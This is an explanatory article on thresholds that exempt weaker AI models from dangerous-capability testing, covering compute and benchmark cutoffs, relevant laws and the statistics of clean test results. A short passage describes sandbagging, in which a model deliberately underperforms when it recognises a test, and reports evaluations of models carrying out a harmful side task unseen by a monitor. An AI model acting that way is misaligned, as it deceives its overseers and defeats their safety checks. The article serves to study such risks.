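# Capability thresholds for exempting AI systems from evaluation requirements

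## What an exemption threshold is

An exemption threshold is a level of ability, or of some measurable proxy for it, below which an AI model is exempt from some or all of the dangerous-capability tests that stronger models must undergo. Some laws, industry codes and company policies set such thresholds. The rationale is that testing for skill in weapons biology or computer intrusion is expensive, and wasteful for a model too weak to have any. However, it is hard to know that a model is too weak without running the tests.

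In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model. It scored well below Claude Opus 5.5, the company's new leading model, on Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many tests into a single estimate of general ability. Anthropic (2026) ran automated tests on Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological weapons risks but skipped further tests with human experts and participants because it considered the model "not at the frontier", meaning not among the most capable. Google DeepMind had reasoned similarly in July. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), its model card (a published summary of properties and tests) for a cheap model, relied on results for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pro had reached none of the company's danger levels, and Flash-Lite showed no material gain over Pro in the relevant fields, so the company thought Flash-Lite unlikely to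 reach them either.

A model's place in the fast or cheap tier of a product line is weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced the first "Instant" model that the company treats as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology. Distance from the frontier is also weak evidence, because the frontier moves. Haiku 5.5 is far behind Opus 5.5, but Anthropic treats it as able to give significant help to a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and put matching safeguards on it. A developer needs an exemption threshold only to support a conclusion that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic didn't need one for known weapons, because it assumed Haiku 5.5 had the ability and guarded against it. It did need one for new weapons, where it concluded that the ability was absent because stronger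 models had fallen short of that level.

### The tests and their price

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research without human direction. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes three levels of effort. A relative assessment compares the new model's scores with those of a model its developer has already judged acceptable. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model has a particular skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as laboratory troubleshooting in virology. In a threat simulation, people using the model, or the model alone, work through a safe version of a long part of an attack, often with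 a control group that works without the model.

Relative assessments rely mostly on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard scoring method, and a computer can usually run it without human help. According to the Forum, a relative assessment takes days, and a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Costs vary far more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collected prices for benchmarks of general ability. One run of a set of airline customer-service tasks can cost 31 cents, while one run of PaperBench, in which a model must replicate published machine-learning research, costs about $9,500. Running nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, and running everything eight times to average out luck would cost roughly $320,000.

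Tests with people cost even more. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks of basic laboratory work, some with AI models and the rest with only the internet. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, put the cost at $1.9 million and the labor at four people for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial's report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, which is not a significant difference. Yet one leading model of early 2025 had already outscored 94 percent of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In this case the written test gave more cause for alarm than the trial, but neither is a perfect guide. Experts consulted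 for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, said that it is hard to design a task that is a good proxy for the real capability, and hard to tell afterwards how good a proxy it was.

METR also observes that most of the cost of a laboratory trial is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Expense is therefore a weaker reason to exempt a small model that could join a trial already under way. Time is still a constraint, because companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it.

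Cyber evaluations can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes the head of EquiStamp, a testing company, as saying that to make a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, his team would have to buy knowledge of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Staff are expensive too. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that the federal government's AI testing center would need $13.7 million a year to monitor the field and run evaluations, with each technical employee costing about $350,000 a year.

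Much of that staff time goes into elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do through better prompts, tools or further training. Elicitation can raise scores greatly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, initially exploited 5 percent of a class of software flaws. After another team gave it better tools, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

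Training compute avoids the elicitation problem. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a developer can forecast it before training begins. However, it is only a loose measure of the model's capabilities.

### Where the line lies

An exemption threshold needs four parts: a measured quantity, a cutoff value, a rule for handling measurement uncertainty, and a list of the tests that a model below the cutoff may skip. People discussing exemption thresholds in public tend to give the value, leave the other parts vague, and confuse the exemption threshold with three other thresholds.

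A hazard threshold is the level of a specific capability at which a model could contribute to severe harm if it had no safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces companies' own definitions, including OpenAI's "High" level for cyber, which covers a model that automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A safeguard trigger is the point at which a developer must add protections. Companies often define the hazard threshold and the safeguard trigger as a single threshold, but a model can meet one without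 meeting the other. This may have happened with Haiku 5.5, because Anthropic applied the safeguards without the human tests that might have shown whether the model needed them.

Koessler and colleagues recommend deciding how much harm is tolerable and using that to help set the capability level that calls for action. They would use training compute only as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look. An exemption threshold is such a filter, and it can be no clearer than the hazard threshold it depends on. This is a weakness at present because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, the same cyber ability can cross OpenAI's threshold, which concerns what a model can do, but not Google DeepMind's, which concerns additional expected harm.

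The exemption threshold must also be some way below the hazard threshold, because a measured score can understate the danger. On an invented scale of general ability, a typical model becomes hazardous in biology at 150, marked H.

```
80    90    100   110   120   130   140   150   160
|-----|-----|-----|-----|-----|-----|-----|-----|
      A                 E        B        H
<------- exempt -------><--- full evaluation --->
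```

Suppose a score can be too low by as much as 30 points: 10 because a determined user may get more out of the model than the testers did, and 20 because a model may be better at biology than at most other things. (Haiku 5.5 beat two stronger Claude models on the part of one biology test that covered the properties of RNA sequences.) Model A, at 90, could perform like a model at 120 at worst, which is still below H. Model B, at 135, is 15 points below H but could perform like a model at 165, so it needs a full evaluation. The exemption threshold E can therefore be no higher than 120, which is 30 points below H.

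### Four degrees of exemption

An exemption can mean anything from no testing at all to a shorter report. As an example of no testing, the Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers may set a level of training compute below which a model skips assessment, unless it is specialized in a worrying way, such as by training mainly on biological sequence data.

Under screening only, the model takes a test that is easy to run, usually an automated benchmark, and the result decides whether a full evaluation follows. Haiku 5.5's screening was fairly demanding, with four automated tests that bore directly on chemical and biological weapons. A general comparison with another model provides less evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives only two reasons for using Gemini 3 Pro's results for both models: Flash is less capable than Pro, and Pro reached no critical level.

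A developer may instead run the full evaluation itself and be exempt only from outside evaluation. Politico reported, according to Semafor's *View*, that the White House's vetting of AI models for cyber risk would cover only US developers' top products and leave out lower-cost ones. How much scrutiny an exempt model avoids depends on how good outside testing is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Exempting weak models could give these evaluators more time for strong ones.

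The mildest degree of exemption is reduced reporting, where the developer still runs the evaluations but publishes less about them. The Flash-Lite card has one paragraph on severe dangers and refers the reader to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for the rest. Reduced reporting can leave out the comparison an exemption is based on, so that nobody outside the company can check it.

### Two ways to be wrong

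| | Model is below the hazard threshold | Model exceeds the hazard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skips the full evaluation | Correct exemption: a saving of time and money | False exemption: a hazardous model goes out and nobody knows |
| Developer runs the full evaluation | Needless testing: a cost that changes no decision | Correct testing: a chance to find the hazard and add safeguards |

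Raising the exemption threshold reduces needless testing but makes false exemptions more likely. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may lean toward testing too many models, because missing a harmful capability has more serious consequences than running an extra test.

California's SB 53, as Anterola and colleagues summarize it, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Counting only a $1 billion loss, a $2 million laboratory trial with human participants is worth its price if it has better than roughly a 1-in-500 chance of averting that loss. A $9,500 automated test needs a chance of only about 1 in 105,000. It is hard to be confident that the chance is lower than that for any reasonably modern model, so the case for skipping the automated tests is much weaker than the case for skipping the human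 trial.

Whether a release can be reversed also matters. METR accepts that a company may release a model between in-depth trials if it can tighten the safeguards later. A company cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them.

### Showing presence and showing absence

A successful test gives a lower bound on a model's capability. If a model has broken into a well-defended system under fair conditions even once, its true ability is at least that high. An exemption requires an upper bound, which means grounds for believing that the model's ability is no higher than some level below the hazard threshold. Only failures can provide evidence for an upper bound, and they are much weaker evidence than successes are for a lower bound.

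Part of the weakness is chance. If a model fails a hazardous task 20 times out of 20, its observed success rate is zero, but a model that succeeds one time in ten would also fail all 20 attempts in about one trial out of eight. Statisticians account for this by calculating an upper confidence bound from the test data. At 95 percent confidence, the bound falls below the true success rate in no more than five of every hundred repetitions of the whole test. For 20 failures in 20 attempts, the bound is about 14 percent, which is the figure to compare with an exemption threshold instead of the observed rate of zero.

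More attempts would lower the bound but wouldn't make up for poor elicitation, because the bound describes the model only as the testers used it, with their prompts and tools. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability at all, because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have brought out the best a model can do. They are right to warn against certainty, and the jump from 5 percent to 100 percent shows how large the error can be. But their argument doesn't rule out every exemption, for a reason given in their own paper. Where the danger is misuse by people, the relevant limit is what an attacker could get the model to do. Testers who have better access and more skill than the likely attackers can, in principle, put a ceiling on that. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations manage this, and they add that publishing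 a model's weights leaves testers with little advantage over attackers.

The argument from misuse does not apply when the concern is the model's own conduct. A model that recognizes a test may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and its failures then do not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. Anthropic still tested Haiku 5.5 for unintended conduct because it held that a less capable model can still act in ways its developer did not intend. It tested whether the model could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor could not see the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 percent of the time on one test, compared with 49 percent for Opus 5.5, partly because Haiku 5.5 often declined to try.

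## Training compute, benchmark scores and capability indexes as the measure

An exemption threshold can be based on training compute, benchmark scores or a capability index, and the measures available earliest are usually the least accurate. Legislators like training compute because it is available before a model exists. A benchmark score requires a working model but reflects what the model can do. A capability index is steadier than any single benchmark but takes longer to produce. Apart from a few specialized benchmarks, none of these measures dangerous skills directly, so their usefulness depends on how well they predict those skills.

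### Training compute

The compute needed to train most language models is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Outsiders often have to guess the parameter and token counts, because many companies publish neither.

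Within one family of models, compute predicts general ability well. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, extracted a common component from models' scores on standard benchmarks. Within each family, this component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But the families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability, so a single compute threshold corresponds to a different level of ability for each developer.

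Three laws use such a threshold all the same.

| Law | Threshold | What follows above it | Way out for a weak model above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the provider must evaluate the model and reduce the risks | The provider can contest the presumption under Article 52 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a report with each new model; a developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework | None |
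| New York's RAISE Act, with an effective date of January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Similar duties, after amendments modeled on California's law | None |

Of the three thresholds, only the European one triggers a direct legal duty to test. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes an extract from California's statute, which requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the tests. Falling below 10^26 operations therefore exempts a developer only from having a public plan, since the statute requires no particular evaluation.

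The European threshold also allows exceptions in both directions. Under Article 51, which the compliance company Prighter reproduces, the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider can argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model is still presumed to pose systemic risk.

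This route seems suited to a model that used a lot of compute but performs poorly. To use it, though, the provider has to show that the model lacks an ability, and the best evidence for that comes from the evaluations the provider hopes to avoid. Outsiders may also never learn that a challenge succeeded. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not providers' arguments or its replies, so the only public sign could be that a model is missing from the list.

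The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a legal instrument for amending details of a law without passing a new one. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, called for a new way of designating models and in particular a higher compute threshold (MLex, *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code*, 2025). A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said the experts preferred 10^26 FLOP. In February 2026, the Commission made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in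 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although EU governments had joined the experts in asking for one and tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

The experts are right if the threshold is meant to direct attention to the most capable models, because as developers spend more, a fixed threshold will eventually cover models that nobody considers advanced. But a threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should fall, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace has held, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in the middle of 2023 would take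 about 2.6 × 10^23 at the end of 2026, roughly one thirty-eighth as much. The paper's range for the halving time is five to fourteen months, so the reduction could be anywhere from 8-fold to more than 300-fold. Even an 8-fold reduction would put a model with the abilities of 2023's leaders well below the European threshold. An exemption threshold should be tied to a fixed level of danger, so raising the figure to 10^26 would make compute a worse basis for exemption, even if it made the law easier to run.

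### How the link between compute and ability loosens

The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of the teacher's writing takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, some 200 times less than the European threshold. Even if a regulator also counted the compute a 400-billion-parameter teacher would use to generate the text, about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, the total would be less than a tenth of the threshold. The student's developer doesn't need to own the teacher. In July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot, whose models rival leading US ones, of improperly distilling US models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models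 to be spared US tests, sources say*.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, can add a lot of ability for little extra compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion parameters active at a time, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which in January 2025 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several math and programming benchmarks. SB 53 partly allows for such gains by counting the compute that a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. But total compute can still understate a model's ability, because each unit can add more ability at that stage than in the original run.

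The training total excludes inference compute, which a model uses while answering. A user can increase inference compute by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping one that works. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of writing a working attack on a program. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. Repeated attempts matter most in cybersecurity, where an attacker can often check immediately whether one has worked. In biology, by contrast, a wrong answer may take weeks of laboratory work to expose.

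A developer can also evade a compute threshold by stopping just short of it or building on another company's model. High compute is still a reasonable trigger for examining a model more closely, since nobody can use 10^26 operations by accident, but low compute is a poor reason to exempt one. A model trained with little compute may still be dangerous if it learned from a stronger model, was trained intensively in a narrow skill or was built with an unusually efficient method, and a regulator cannot tell from the compute total whether any of these apply.

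### Benchmark scores

Developers run benchmarks on the finished model, so the scores reflect the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies whose models are well behind the best, shows how a developer might base an exemption on benchmarks. If a model fails even one of three conditions, the company must begin more intensive evaluations.

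Under the general capability threshold, the model must score below a set limit on each of several general benchmarks, in areas such as question answering, math and programming. METR left each company to choose the limits but advised setting them conservatively below the best scores of early 2024. As a guide, it listed known models' scores, such as 76.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Because the limits refer to a fixed date, they do not rise as the best models improve. Small general-purpose models have long since passed GPT-4o's score on MATH, so a company using the template as written would have to give most of its new models the full evaluation.

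The pre-hazard thresholds apply the same rule to inexpensive benchmarks in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. METR recommends setting these limits well below the scores of both human experts and the reference models. On ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79 percent and GPT-4o 57.4 percent. On BioLP-Bench, which requires finding mistakes in such procedures, the average expert scored 38.4 percent and GPT-4o 20 percent. A company might choose limits of 45 and 15 percent. A model that scored 44 and 17 percent would lose its exemption because it exceeded the second limit, even though it scored far below the experts on both tests.

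The last condition is that the model must not have had special training on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences, beyond what a typical language model gets. Benchmarks written in English could miss a skill that comes from such data. A developer can easily disclose what it trained on, but outsiders usually cannot verify the disclosure.

Requiring a model to stay below every limit protects against false exemptions, because a single score above a limit ends the exemption. It also leads to needless tests. If a weak model has a 5 percent chance of exceeding each of eight limits by luck, and the eight results are independent, it has a 34 percent chance of exceeding at least one. The protection seems worth the extra tests, because running a cheap benchmark a second time can settle many of the doubtful cases.

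Once a model fails a condition, the company must run METR's full capability evaluation. It must repeat the evaluation at least every six months, and for any model with at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one evaluated. METR also wants the company to forecast how much compute would take its models past the limits. This forecast is a better measure than a fixed compute figure set in law because the company can fit it to its own models.

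### Magic's trigger and Microsoft's indicators

Magic, a US company that develops AI for programming, adopted an AGI Readiness Policy in 2024. The policy requires the company to plan a full system of dangerous capability evaluations once a model scores above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Magic must do this before substantial further development or public deployment. It also has private benchmarks with undisclosed thresholds, which trigger the same requirement if its model does significantly better on them than public models.

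METR's template lists a LiveCodeBench score of 48.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Magic's trigger was just above the level of a leading model of mid-2024. That score comes from problems dated April to June 2024. The benchmark's maintainers keep adding new problems so that models can't have seen the answers in training. As a result, 50 percent on one set may not represent the same ability as 50 percent on the next. A threshold on a benchmark like this has to name the version as well as the score.

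Another problem is that the trigger measures programming ability, while the dangers Magic lists include help with biological weapons, according to METR. Programming ability is a fair proxy for cyber ability but a loose one for ability in biology. The trigger makes sense for a company that builds only coding models, where programming is likely to be the first skill to become hazardous, but a company with a general-purpose model shouldn't copy it.

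Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of 2025 uses a broader set of benchmarks. In what it calls a leading indicator assessment, the company tests its most advanced models on general, scientific and mathematical reasoning, long texts, spatial understanding, autonomous planning and tool use, and software engineering. It regards these abilities as precursors of dangerous ones. It tests during and after the main stage of training, again before deployment, and at least every six months afterwards, because new tools and further training can improve a model after release. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, which rates its weapons, cyber and autonomy skills as low, medium, high or critical.

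Microsoft's approach is less likely than Magic's to miss a model that is strong in an unexpected way. But an outsider cannot reproduce the decision, because the framework gives no score at which a model counts as frontier. METR's excerpts show that Microsoft also prefers qualitative thresholds at the deeper stage, which it considers more flexible while the science is still developing. That flexibility is reasonable for a full evaluation, where experts weigh many kinds of evidence, but in an exemption decision it lets the company choose the cutoff after seeing the scores.

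### The US framework of August 2026

The US government has chosen to select models by measuring a dangerous skill directly. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026 as Executive Order 14409, orders several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber ability and to determine the score or level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the designation. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

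The White House presented the resulting framework to companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the relevant capabilities are cyber capabilities shown on benchmarks, and that companies and the White House may disagree about which models qualify.

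If those accounts are right, the threshold is relative to the best model, which is a serious weakness in an exemption. If the best model scores 60 on a cyber test this year and 90 next year, a model that scores 60 would be reviewed this year but not next year, although it would be just as capable. Defenders may have repaired more software by then, which would reduce some of the danger, but nothing guarantees that they will repair it as fast as the leading model improves. The classified benchmark could contain a fixed minimum that corrects for this, but outsiders can't check.

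Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were exempt whatever their ability. The Straits Times reported that this included Chinese models, some of which compete with the best US products. Semafor reported an exemption for lower-cost products. This may be the same rule, since *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) uses both terms in its headline. Neither price nor openness measures ability. Openness is a reason for more testing before release, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and its developer cannot take it back.

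The exemption for open models may have been short-lived. Xinhua's sources already expected that an open model could face review after a leap in ability. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. But the framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question.

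A public cyber benchmark would tell attackers what the government worries about and let developers train for the test, but secrecy removes the usual ways of finding mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors. This would let people with security clearances check the threshold without publishing it. It would not help the public learn which models had been reviewed. OpenAI has said it submitted its Astra model, but as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out, companies don't have to disclose whether they took part.

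### How developers can game a benchmark

If models that score below a benchmark threshold are exempt from evaluation, the danger is a score that is too low. A developer can get one without falsifying anything, by using plain prompts, providing few tools or allowing only one attempt. Inflated scores, for instance from training on the test questions, are the more common worry, but they do little harm here because they only lead to an evaluation the model didn't need.

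The number of attempts a model gets can change its benchmark score substantially. In METR's template, the reference score for o1-preview on ProtocolQA uses consensus of 32, meaning that the model answers each question 32 times and the most common answer counts. Other entries use a single attempt. If a model choosing between two plausible answers picks the right one 60 percent of the time, it scores 60 percent on such questions with one attempt, but about 88 percent with a majority vote over 33 independent attempts. A company that tests with single attempts and compares the result with a limit derived from majority votes could therefore exempt a model that is as good as the reference. An exemption rule should fix the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring method along with the limit.

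### Capability indexes

Any single benchmark also eventually stops being useful. Once most models score above 95 percent, the differences between them are mostly noise, and a threshold has to move to a harder test on which older models may have no score. Capability indexes address this by putting models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, borrows its method from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that one number describes a model's general ability and two numbers describe each benchmark:

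```
expected score of model m on benchmark b  =  1 / (1 + exp(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))
```

C_m is the model's capability. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50 percent. The slope a_b is how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones across all models and benchmarks at once. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

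Take two invented benchmarks. Benchmark X has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and benchmark Y has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A new model scores 60 percent on X and 20 percent on Y. Solving the equation for C gives

```
from X:   C = 140 + ln(0.60 / 0.40) / 0.1  =  144.1
from Y:   C = 150 + ln(0.20 / 0.80) / 0.2  =  143.1
```

The ability estimate that best fits both scores is about 143.4. It is slightly closer to the estimate from Y because scores on Y change faster with ability in this range. An easy benchmark adds almost no information about the model's ability. If its difficulty is 100 and its slope is 0.1, the expected score is 98.7 percent for this model and 99.3 percent for a model at 150, and a few badly written questions could hide that difference.

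A capability index can be calculated only after a model has taken a fair number of tests, but a developer can do this before release and, within a model family, can forecast the index from compute. The index is best at predicting a model's scores on other general benchmarks. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, the strongest common component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks. A third and much smaller component mostly reflected programming. Because cybersecurity relies heavily on programming skill, a model's ability in it may follow the general score less closely than its ability in most other subjects.

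### From general ability to dangerous skills

An exemption based on an index needs the general score to predict the hazardous one. A factor model makes the requirement exact. Express both scores in standard deviations from the average of all tested models, and write

```
hazardous skill  =  r × general score  +  remainder
```

Here r is the correlation between the two scores, and the remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Suppose the hazard threshold is one standard deviation above average, and a model's general score is one standard deviation below. The chance that this model exceeds the hazard threshold depends heavily on r, assuming the remainder follows a bell curve. That assumption does not hold for models with unusual training.

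| Correlation r | Predicted hazardous skill | Standard deviation of the remainder | Chance of exceeding the hazard threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.44 | About 1 in 150,000 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.60 | About 1 in 740 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.80 | About 1 in 44 |

Correlations of 0.8 and 0.9 both count as strong in most research, but here the rate of false exemptions is 200 times higher at 0.8 than at 0.9.

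The measured correlations are strong for written tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared a general capability score with results on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and found that the two rise closely together. This is expected, since the questions mostly test knowledge, and models with more general knowledge also have more knowledge of these subjects. Practical skills may not be as predictable. On eyeballvul, a test of finding security flaws in real software, METR's template lists a score of 14.1 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 13.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the latter was the stronger model on most general benchmarks. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's clear advantage in general ability did not give it a clear advantage in finding flaws.

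A strong correlation can also mislead because of the models that went into it. Researchers usually calculate it over everything from tiny models to the best available, and over such a range almost any two abilities rise together. The models whose exemption is in doubt are much more alike. Suppose the correlation over all models is 0.9, and the general scores of the doubtful ones vary only a quarter as much. If the remainder varies as much as before, the correlation among them is

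```
(0.9 × 0.25) / √(1 − 0.9² + 0.9² × 0.25²)  =  0.46
```

The prediction for any one model is no worse than before, but the index is now a poor guide to which of these models is more dangerous. A small difference in index between an exempt model and one that needs testing therefore means little. For an exemption, the useful figure is the size of the prediction error among models near the threshold, measured in the units of the hazardous test, which a correlation alone does not provide.

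A capability index is harder to lower deliberately than a single benchmark score. If an index rests on ten equally informative benchmarks, a deliberately poor result on one lowers it by only about a tenth as much as it would if the index rested on that benchmark alone. Developers also advertise general benchmark scores to customers, which gives them a commercial reason to keep those scores high. They have no such reason to advertise a model's skill in weapons biology. A low general score is therefore more believable than the same company's low score on a test of hazardous capabilities, though it is less relevant. Using both, as METR's template does, makes it harder for a company to obtain an exemption through weak testing, because it would also have to make its product look worse to customers.

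## What a clean test result proves about one model

General scores are only indirect evidence of how a model would do at a dangerous task. A developer can also test the model on the task itself and count the successes. If the model never succeeds, the result is clean, and the number of attempts determines the upper confidence bound on its success rate at tasks like these.

### Zero successes

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance has shrunk to 5 percent:

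```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

A model with a success rate above this bound would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and because e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95 percent bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
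| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

The rule is common in medicine. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and the companies do so. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would have put their rate below 2.4 per 1,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the exact formula works at any confidence level. At 99 percent confidence, the bound is 1 − 0.01^(1/n), or about 4.6/n.

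Tests of AI models on long tasks rarely include 1,250 attempts. In the spring of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. The model succeeded three times, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would fail all ten attempts only about 3 percent of the time, so ten attempts are enough to detect ability at that level. But a model with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail every attempt 35 percent of the time.

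A report that a model "failed every time" therefore means little without the number of attempts. In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The upper bound on Sol's success rate is 22 percent if it also had 12 attempts, but 63 percent if it had three. Tight bounds on such tests are expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, so 299 runs would cost about $50,000. A failing model could cost more per run, because it may keep working until its budget runs out.

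Counting only complete successes also hides near misses. According to AISI, when Mythos Preview first completed another of AISI's simulated attacks, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average. A model that regularly reaches step 22 but never finishes gives much less reason for an exemption than one that stops at step 2, although both have the same clean result.

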